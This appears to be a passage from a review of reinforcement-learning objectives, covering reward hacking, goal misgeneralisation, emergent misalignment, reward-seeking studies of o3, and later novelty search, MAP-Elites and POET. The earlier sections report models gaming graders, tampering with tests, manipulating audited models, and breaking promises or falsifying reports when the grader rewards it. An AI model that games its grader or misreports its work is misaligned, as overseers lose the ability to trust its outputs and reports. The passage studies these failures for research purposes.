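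After the changes, the trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although no part of the reward targeted realism directly. Rosu and Wang also sorted 81,000 transcripts by the strategy the auditor used. The auditors that gamed their rewards had become aggressive or manipulative, or pressured models into confessing. The best auditor ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario to see how the audited model's responses changed.

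These results are good evidence that a better reward can fix a particular failure. But designers have to notice the failure first, and they would have missed this one if they had looked only at the score.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward measures.

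The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The obstacles and enemies varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

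In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other, even though it was not badly written. Unlike in the cases of underspecification, the behaviour was consistent across random seeds. A designer who compared several trained agents would have seen them agree, and could have taken this as a reason for confidence.

Saying that an agent "has" a goal can be vague, so Langosco and colleagues give a formal test. For a record τ of what an agent did, they compare two explanations. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule without any goal. The first has the probability

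p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) · η(R)

where the sum runs over possible rewards and η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if this exceeds the probability under the second explanation, on average, while the agent earns little of the intended reward. Bayes' rule then indicates which goal the agent seems to have.

A common choice is to make p(τ|R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that an agent is more likely to act in ways that earn more R. Suppose coins and level ends are each worth 1 under the matching goal, and the two goals were equally plausible beforehand and are equally easy to satisfy. If the agent runs past a coin without collecting it and reaches the end, the "end" goal becomes e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the "coin" goal. After ten such levels, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The calculation identifies which goal best fits the agent's behaviour,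 but not what happens inside the agent.

The coin had some effect on the CoinRun agents' behavior, since they missed it less often than an agent would have if the coin were invisible. "Go right" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of what they learned.

Agents in other games learned other substitutes for the intended goal. In one maze, agents were trained to reach a yellow line. When they were later offered a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always a good idea. When keys became plentiful, the agents still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys gained them nothing.

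Designers would like to know beforehand which substitute an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one task or several in turn, and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove what the agents pursued. This fits the yellow gem example, but to predict what an agent will pursue, designers need to know which features are salient to the network, and these may differ from the ones people notice.

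More varied training can solve the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. An agent that ignored the coin in all of those levels would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so even a small difference in reward can change the goal an agent learns if the difference occurs often enough in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in the level.

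The amount of variation needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The kind of variation also matters. The CoinRun levels had diverse layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so designers would have had to anticipate that agents might confuse the two in order to train against it.

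### Narrow training with broad effects

Both problems above arise on the task the model was trained to do, but training a language model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave hostile and harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

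This kind of training, known as fine-tuning, usually minimizes the model's error in predicting the next word of the new examples. That objective does not constrain answers to other questions, so a model could in principle learn the narrow task and stay the same elsewhere.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. They did not find a run that kept the model better aligned overall with a similar or lower training loss. This is only one task, but the result suggests that the broad misalignment is not just an accident of how training proceeded.

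Zhang and colleagues found that the broad misalignment was uneven, and that they could partly predict its pattern from the model before fine-tuning. They gave that earlier model only the test questions and recorded its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. These helped predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for the training examples and the test questions in overlapping directions, with moderate to high similarity. So the narrow training seems to have changed something that the model also used elsewhere. Designers can't see such effects in the loss, but they may be able to predict some of them from the starting model.

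Specification gaming can also cause emergent misalignment. Anthropic studied this in November 2025 in the kind of reinforcement learning that it uses for its production models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, writing that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to misalignment well beyond the training tasks. Their explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to distinguish the grader's approval from the real task. So besides producing bad solutions to one task, a faulty objective may teach the model something that it carries into tasks with sound objectives.

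The effect of cheating on a model may depend partly on whether its instructions permit the cheating. Inoculation prompting uses training instructions that permit the unwanted behaviour, so the model no longer disobeys them when it earns reward that way. Højmark and colleagues say that this partly reduces the harm, but that the model can still generalise in undesirable ways.

### Does the model want what its grader wants?

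A model might learn to predict what its grader will reward and do that, whatever the task is. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and changes its behaviour based on what it predicts the grader will reward. A model could also score highly without reward-seeking, by having good habits.

When the grader rewards what the designers intended, ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows the designers' intentions, because both do the same things and earn the same reward. Reading the model's written reasoning helps somewhat, but it misses cases. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

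Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the grader's preference as a fact, rather than stating it in the prompt, which a capable model may recognise as a test.

In an early version of the experiment, the documents described what only one party wanted. This failed, because the model drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, and reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law. So the final version always sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy learns the reverse.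 If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

Logits (log-odds) give changes near 0% or 100% more weight than percentage points do. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this error to that version having learned its preference only weakly. That is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the error still leaves some doubt about small differences.

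They then applied the method to four stages of one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on some of the more complex tasks.

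These tests concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, but another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

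| Stage of o3 training | Broke promise: grader wants task finished | Broke promise: grader wants honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Before reading any documents about the grader, it already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The documents that changed its behaviour were those saying that the grader valued honesty. Early and late models differed in a similar way in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

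Specification gaming made models more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tasks by tampering with the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not describe the tricks these models had used, so the change was broader than memorised tricks.

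Højmark and colleagues studied a single o3 run, and other runs may go differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The result counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, but it is hard to say how much. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their own documents to work reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the method failed.

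### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If some runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, designers need to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij with collaborators at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait here is any property of a model's behaviour that can become more or less common during training, such as cheating or seeking reward. The framework quantifies the pressures that change how common a trait is, so researchers can measure explanations they would otherwise only argue about.

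One prediction is that if total training stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simplified example, separate from the framework's equations, shows why.

Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. A model could learn a local trick, which works in only one environment, or a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards. Each local trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. If all 20 rounds use one environment, both strategies double 20 times and the trick keeps its lead. If the rounds are split evenly between two environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only 10 times, while the general strategy still doubles 20 times and roughly catches up. With four environments, each trick doubles 5 times, and the general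 strategy ends with about 33 times the weight of any one trick.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a separate toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before this reasoning takes over. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

These models show only how reward-seeking could win. Arithmetic, careful reading and sincerely trying to do what the user asked also work across many environments, and varied training should favour all of these over tricks that work in only a few. Which one gains most depends on how common each is to begin with and how reliably it earns reward, and in particular on how often the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted.

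In CoinRun, moving the coin around during training distinguishes an agent that seeks the coin from one that just goes right, because only the first still earns the full reward. It can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that does whatever earns reward, because both behave the same way wherever the coin is. Varying the training environment, the usual fix for a wrong goal, therefore has no direct effect on reward-seeking and may even encourage it.

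### What designers can still do

A fixed objective makes these failures easier to find and correct. People can read it and look for loopholes, as Krcah could with his formula for a jump. They can compare early and late versions of a model on the same scale. They can also change one thing and train again, which is how Langosco and colleagues found out how many coins they had to move.

Designers can use this control to encourage good behaviour as well as remove bad behaviour. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). The models improved on a range of alignment tests. OpenAI's training data and environments are not public, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat the work with open models and data they generated themselves.

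Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps, each with 32 situations and 16 attempts at every situation. The total of 51,200 attempts is a small amount of training for a language model. The model then showed more of the desired traits in subject areas left out of training, did better on other alignment tests, and held up better against prompts that tried to push it into a harmful persona. The same approach had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve.

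The successful case shows that designers can sometimes use a narrow reward to get broad improvements, much as narrow training can do broad harm. It is harder to tell why the model improved, because its scores on alignment tests would rise whether it became more truthful or better at recognising that graders reward truthfulness. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the model stays truthful after it learns that its grader rewards something else.

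## How can a search make progress without a target?

When reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation occurs, training has produced a system that scores well. On some problems training never produces one, because the changes that raise the score lead to a dead end. Designers can sometimes get better results on these problems by not rewarding progress towards the goal at all. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced a method for doing this in 2008, argue that most ambitious goals have this problem.

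### Deceptive objectives

Most search methods build on whatever has scored best so far, assuming that a better score means they are closer to a solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate how this assumption can fail with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so a person has to push them together first to get free. That push would lower a score based on how far apart the fingers are.

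An objective is deceptive if it steers a search away from the solution. The search then discards stepping stones, which are artifacts that score poorly on the objective but can lead to better ones. For example, suppose designers want a two-legged robot to walk, so they score each robot by how far it travels. The early robots all fall over, and the one that falls furthest gets the best score, so the search favors robots that fall further. A robot that swings its legs back and forth is closer to walking, but the search discards it if it covers less distance.

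Researchers have several remedies for deception, and Lehman and Stanley think each has a weakness. Designers can protect variety in the population, but the misleading score still guides the search. They can set a series of easier goals, but then they have to know the intermediate steps beforehand. They can make candidates compete, so that the challenge grows as they improve, but the candidates often stall at a mediocre level or cycle through the same strategies.

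In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) claim that most ambitious objectives do not "illuminate a path to themselves", because the more ambitious a goal is, the less the intermediate steps resemble it. Humans descend from flatworms, but nobody trying to breed a human would have picked a flatworm as promising. Mathematics and technology have also advanced without one fixed goal, and visitors to Picbreeder mostly found their pictures of cars and faces by breeding pictures that looked like something else. These examples show that processes without a final goal can produce complex things, but not that a process with a goal would have failed, so Lehman and Stanley also ran experiments.

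### How novelty search works

Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Designers first choose a behaviour space, the features by which the search judges whether two candidates differ. For a robot in a maze, they might use only the point where it ends up, so that each robot's behaviour is a pair of coordinates. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Make randomly changed copies of the current candidates, run them, and record how each one behaves.
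2. Measure how far each behaviour is from those of the current population and from those in the archive, a store of earlier behaviours.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest behaviours. This is the candidate's novelty.
4. Add the candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold to the archive, and let the most novel candidates reproduce.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

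where the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

Suppose a robot ends at (3, 4), the archive holds (0, 0), (3, 0) and (6, 8), and k is 2. This example leaves out the rest of the population. The robot's distances to the archived points are 5, 4 and 5, so its novelty is the mean of the two smallest, (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. If the robot then enters the archive and another robot ends at the same spot, the two smallest distances are 0 and 4, and the second robot scores only 2.

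Lehman and Stanley argue that an objective normally describes where a search should go, whereas novelty favours no particular place and depends on where the search has already been. They are replying to critics who call novelty just another objective. Their distinction is fair, because designers fix the formula before the run but not which behaviours will score well. A behaviour that scores well now will score badly once other candidates repeat it.

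The changing score seems to be essential to novelty search. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues measured how widely and evenly a candidate's mutated offspring spread across the behaviour space. They ran novelty search on a maze and on a simulated arm that pushes a ball, then replaced the population with random candidates. The offspring soon spread widely again if the search kept updating the behaviours it used for comparison, but the spread stayed low if the researchers froze those behaviours.

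Their explanation is that no area stays novel for long, so a family line survives only if its members can end up far from their parents. Rewarding distance beyond the area already explored did not have the same effect, because it pushed candidates to the edge of the space, where they scored best by staying put.

Researchers disagree about what the archive contributes. Lehman and Stanley included it to discourage the search from revisiting behaviors it had already found. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue that revisiting is often useful and that the archive can even cause it. They think a key effect of the archive is to correct a lopsided search. For instance, if random changes send most robots to the left, the archive fills with endpoints on the left, and robots that end there get lower novelty scores.

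### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that acted as a compass towards the goal, and a small neural network controlled its movements. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the robot had to go through areas much further from the goal before reaching it.

They compared three ways of choosing which networks reproduced, using the same evolutionary algorithm and settings. Fitness-based search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. Novelty search rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, measured by squared distance. The third method gave every robot a random score. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (tests of one robot) per run. A robot solved the maze if it ended within five units of the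 goal.

| Method | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 in successful runs |
| Fitness-based search | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the medium maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal slowed the search but did not stop it. In the hard maze, this worked no better than giving them random scores. The poor results of random scores also show that novelty search does more than explore at random.

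The advantage extends beyond these two mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports 100 runs of each method in an even more deceptive maze. Fitness-based search never solved it, novelty search solved it 48 times, and surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from recent trends, solved it 67 times. Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walkers, with 50 runs per method. The best walker from each run travelled 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with a reward for distance. The best walker across all runs travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance reward.

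Novelty search ignores the goal when choosing parents, but the researchers running the maze experiments still checked every robot against it to know when to stop. Anyone who wants a particular result still has to be able to recognise it.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail MAP-Elites, an algorithm that combines variety with a measure of quality. Designers choose a performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features they care about, such as height and weight. They divide the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of its candidate, and works out which cell the copy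 belongs to. It places the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the current occupant.

Suppose the fastest tall, light robot so far moves at 3 metres per minute. A changed copy of a short robot is tall and light, and moves at 4. It replaces the previous robot in the tall, light cell, even though a heavy robot elsewhere in the grid moves at 10. If all the robots had competed on speed, the heavy robot's descendants would probably have replaced the others.

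Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect whether patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than the alternatives and found better networks for its cells. Its best networks also outperformed those from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They think the ordinary algorithm did worse because of deception, in which following immediate improvements leads a search away from the best solutions. When they traced the ancestors of four good networks, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, so networks of one kind had served as stepping stones to another. The results fit the argument about stepping stones well, but they were preliminary, and Mouret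 and Clune planned to redo them.

MAP-Elites keeps the same performance score throughout a run, but candidates compete only with others of their own kind, so stepping stones can survive under a fixed objective. Designers can also use the method to learn things they would struggle to write into a score. Clune and other researchers had earlier evolved soft robots from four materials, and the search rarely used the stiff one that resembled bone. The researchers could have rewarded its use, but they didn't know how much would help. By making the amount of this material a feature of the grid, designers can look for the best robot at every level.

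### Letting anything good enough reproduce

Designers can also set a minimal criterion, a threshold that candidates must meet to reproduce, like the colour-matching rule in Chromaria. Scoring above the threshold brings no further advantage. If the threshold is 10, candidates that score 12 and 90 are equally able to reproduce, so the search can explore what develops from the weaker one instead of discarding it early.

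In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) used minimal criteria to evolve mazes alongside the agents that run through them. An agent has to solve at least one maze, and each maze has to be solved by at least one agent. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. The criterion for mazes rules out those that no current agent can solve, without specifying what a good maze looks like.

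Designers can also use a threshold to keep novelty search out of useless regions, by giving no credit for novelty there. But they then have to know which regions are useless, and a threshold that is too strict will remove stepping stones, just as a deceptive objective does.

### Designers still choose what counts as different

The most serious objection to calling novelty search undirected is that designers direct it when they choose the behaviour space. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) points out that this choice is task-specific and requires prior knowledge. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that exploration, diversity and final reward therefore all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

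The search succeeds in the maze largely because of the choice of behaviour space. The task is to reach a place, and the behaviour space consists of places, so a search that keeps finding new ones will eventually find the goal. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, call such a space aligned with quality. Doncieux and colleagues describe a space that isn't aligned, in which robots are classified by the direction they face at the end. A robot could then produce every possible behaviour by spinning on the spot, without having to explore the maze.

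Lehman and Stanley showed how much the choice of features matters by having novelty search compare robots only by their distance from the goal. Robots at the same distance then counted as identical, even if one was in a dead end and another was on the right path. With this single feature, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

They also found that the description of behaviour can be very coarse. They divided the maze into squares and treated robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two to many millions on each side, with 40 runs for each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the hard maze within 500,000 evaluations. With the worst grid, which had 16 squares, the search took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure. So designers can measure behaviour coarsely and without knowing the route,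 as long as the features they choose distinguish the stepping stones from one another.

MAP-Elites needs suitable features too, even though it also rewards performance. Pugh and colleagues note that people often want variety in features that have little to do with quality, such as the number of legs on a walking creature. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2016) reports that searches driven by such features miss the best solutions when a maze is deceptive enough. Using several sets of features at once helped. Designers can then choose one set to guide the search and another for the variety they want.

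### When there are too many ways to be new

Novelty search can also waste evaluations on differences that don't matter. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. A robot could then do something new just by leaving in a slightly different direction. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search did no better, solving it in 2, which is not a significant difference.

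*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly if the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. It addresses this by adding a fitness objective.

Lehman and Stanley's best reply is an experiment in which they recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run. This gave the behaviour space 400 dimensions instead of two, but novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as efficiently. They credit this partly to their evolutionary algorithm, which starts with simple networks and adds parts gradually, so simple behaviours come before chaotic ones. The walls also limited where robots could go, and any path that ended at the goal counted as a success.

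A theoretical result helps explain both experiments. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. Designers could not otherwise sample behaviours this way, because they cannot pick a final position at random and directly produce a network that reaches it. They can choose a network's parameters at random, but most random networks may do much the same thing, such as driving into the nearest wall.

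If a search samples behaviours evenly and a fraction p of them solve the problem, it needs 1/p attempts on average. Suppose a maze has 400 areas of equal size and the goal fills one of them. The search then needs about 400 attempts. If robots can also reach an outside region 100 times as large as the maze, it needs about 40,400. Extra dimensions don't increase the number of attempts if the same fraction of behaviours still succeeds. Removing two walls could therefore matter more than adding 398 dimensions, though this calculation can't predict the results of real runs because it leaves out how hard each area is to reach.

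The same reasoning may explain why novelty search has not replaced fixed objectives for tasks such as image recognition. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label 100 photographs as A or B, and nearly all of them are useless. Nothing limits the possible labels the way physics limits what a walking robot can do. Lehman and Stanley accept that classification may not suit novelty search unless designers add artificial constraints.

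Novelty search can also lose fragile solutions. Other researchers have found that it sometimes produces candidates whose offspring vary less than the offspring of candidates from fitness-based search. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that this happens when most offspring fail immediately, for example by crashing in a narrow corridor. A good candidate may then lose its place in the population before it produces a working descendant. A fitness-based search can keep it until something better turns up.

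Novelty search does not guarantee endless invention either. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that even algorithms designed to diverge soon run out of new things to find. A maze robot can always stop at a slightly different point, but Lehman and Stanley remark that this would not impress a human observer.

### Do all ambitious objectives mislead?

Objectives clearly mislead on some problems. In the hard maze, a search that ignored the objective succeeded almost every time, while following the objective was useless. The evidence gives only limited support to Lehman and Stanley's claim that most ambitious objectives mislead, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that all of them do.

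"Abandoning Objectives" calls a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective won't solve it in a reasonable time. Following the objective therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, which leaves open how many ambitious problems are deceptive. The paper's two mazes can't answer that, because Lehman and Stanley designed them to have misleading dead ends.

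Lehman and Stanley got better evidence from 360 randomly generated mazes, where the shortest route to the goal varied between 10 and 100 steps. They ran each method ten times per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness-based search and coped better with long routes. But every method did worse as the routes grew longer, and none could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes with routes above 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley tentatively conclude that beyond some level of difficulty, it may be futile to aim at a specific goal from a random start. Their results support that conclusion better than the view that the objective caused the failures, because novelty search, which drops the objective, also could not reliably solve most of the hardest mazes.

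AlphaGo is a counterexample to the claim that a fixed objective never works on an ambitious problem. Its designers set out to beat the best human Go players, and they succeeded with a reward for winning that never changed. A defender of Lehman and Stanley could rightly point out that self-play supplied the stepping stones, because the program always had an opponent near its own level. A fixed objective can therefore work on an ambitious problem when another part of the training supplies the stepping stones.

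Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and then an objective to refine them. They don't claim that novelty search is better than objective-based search in general. Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment supports their suggestion, since novelty alone found solutions fastest but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley also suspect a broader trade-off, in which a search can either aim at a modest goal or discover many interesting things that nobody planned. If they are right, designers who drop the objective to get further also lose much of their control over where the search ends up.

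Some systems built on language models keep both an archive and an objective. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Its archive of earlier programs is based partly on MAP-Elites, so a program can serve as a starting point without being the best overall. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released the same year, also saves computing time by rejecting programs that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them. Other researchers keep archives of whole coding agents. A language model can make informed changes where older evolutionary methods make random ones, so it may need fewer stepping stones. In both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, however, people still choose how the programs are scored.

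## How does a system that makes its own tasks keep learning?

Novelty search runs out of things to find partly because the robots' maze never changes. Any agent that trains on a fixed task similarly stops improving once it has mastered the task or got stuck. A system that makes its own tasks can replace each task the agent masters with a slightly harder one.

Difficulty matters because reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts. If an agent always fails at a task, or always succeeds, every attempt earns the same reward, and comparing them can't show which actions were better. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The variance, which measures how much the reward differs between attempts, is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

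*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same formula, under the name learnability, to choose which levels an agent practises on. The formula is only a rough guide, because practice doesn't help with some tasks that have a 50% success rate, such as guessing coin tosses.

### Opponents that improve with the player

In self-play, an agent's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. If a game treats both sides alike and has no draws, the agent's probability p of beating an exact copy stays at 0.5 however strong the agent becomes. Agents trained with self-play have matched or beaten strong human players at Go, StarCraft II, Stratego and Diplomacy.

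The rules and the reward for winning stay fixed, though. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) object in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of self-play at Go will produce a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics. Hughes and colleagues agree that self-play is narrow, but they think the rules help by limiting the search enough for it to keep finding things that are new and learnable. They also think people find the results meaningful largely because people invented the game.

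### Obstacle courses that change with the walkers

POET changes the task itself. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker, which earns reward for moving forward efficiently and loses 100 points if it falls. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, then repeats these steps:

1. Take courses whose agents score at least 200, and randomly change their obstacles, such as the height of stumps or the width of gaps.
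2. Test an agent on each new course. Keep the course only if the agent scores between 50 and 300, and give priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
3. Train each course's own agent on that course.
4. Test agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of it takes over.

An agent solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230, so the filter in step 2 lets in courses that no agent can finish yet. Brant and Stanley's rule excluded mazes that no agent could finish yet, so their mazes could become harder only through drift.

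Transfers between courses were essential. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. The upright agent then moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After the same amount of training, the crouching agent scored 309 on flat ground and the upright one 349. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved no courses in the hardest of three difficulty groups.

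They also trained new agents from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved, using the same optimiser and five attempts per course. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below 230. These agents tended to freeze in front of obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

In another comparison, agents practised on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the harder ones. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the courses that led to the target. That budget is fair in one sense, but it leaves out the steps POET spent on branches that didn't help with that target.

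The targets also favoured POET, because the researchers picked them from courses it had already solved. The results show that a branching collection of tasks can produce skills that direct training misses, but they leave open whether POET could solve a course chosen in advance, which Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of new courses the original POET created and solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The original system described each course with a few numbers, such as the range of gap widths, which limited the variety of possible courses. The improved version drew the ground with a small neural network that could grow more complex during the run. New courses kept appearing throughout its 60,000 iterations, although slightly more slowly after 30,000.

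The improved version also needed a new way to tell courses apart, and it counted two courses as different if the agents ranked in a different order on them. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first on a course with high stumps. Nobody had to list the features that make courses different, which partly answers the objection that designers direct a novelty search by choosing the behaviour space. Designers still chose a world that contains only obstacle courses, and Wang and colleagues expect that even the improved version would eventually run out of courses a walker can physically cross.

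### Choosing tasks by regret

POET creates many courses and discards most of them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a generator to make suitable ones. In unsupervised environment design, people supply an environment with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings. Random settings rarely produce interesting structures. If the generator is rewarded whenever the agent does badly, it learns to make unsolvable mazes.

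Dennis and colleagues rewarded it for regret instead, which is the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's score. Suppose the generator has three levels to choose from:

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 2 | 6 |

A generator that picks the level with the highest regret chooses the hard but solvable one, whereas picking the level with the agent's lowest score would select the impossible one. If practice then raises the agent's score on the solvable level from 2 to 7.5, regret falls to 0.5 and the generator is more likely to pick a different level.

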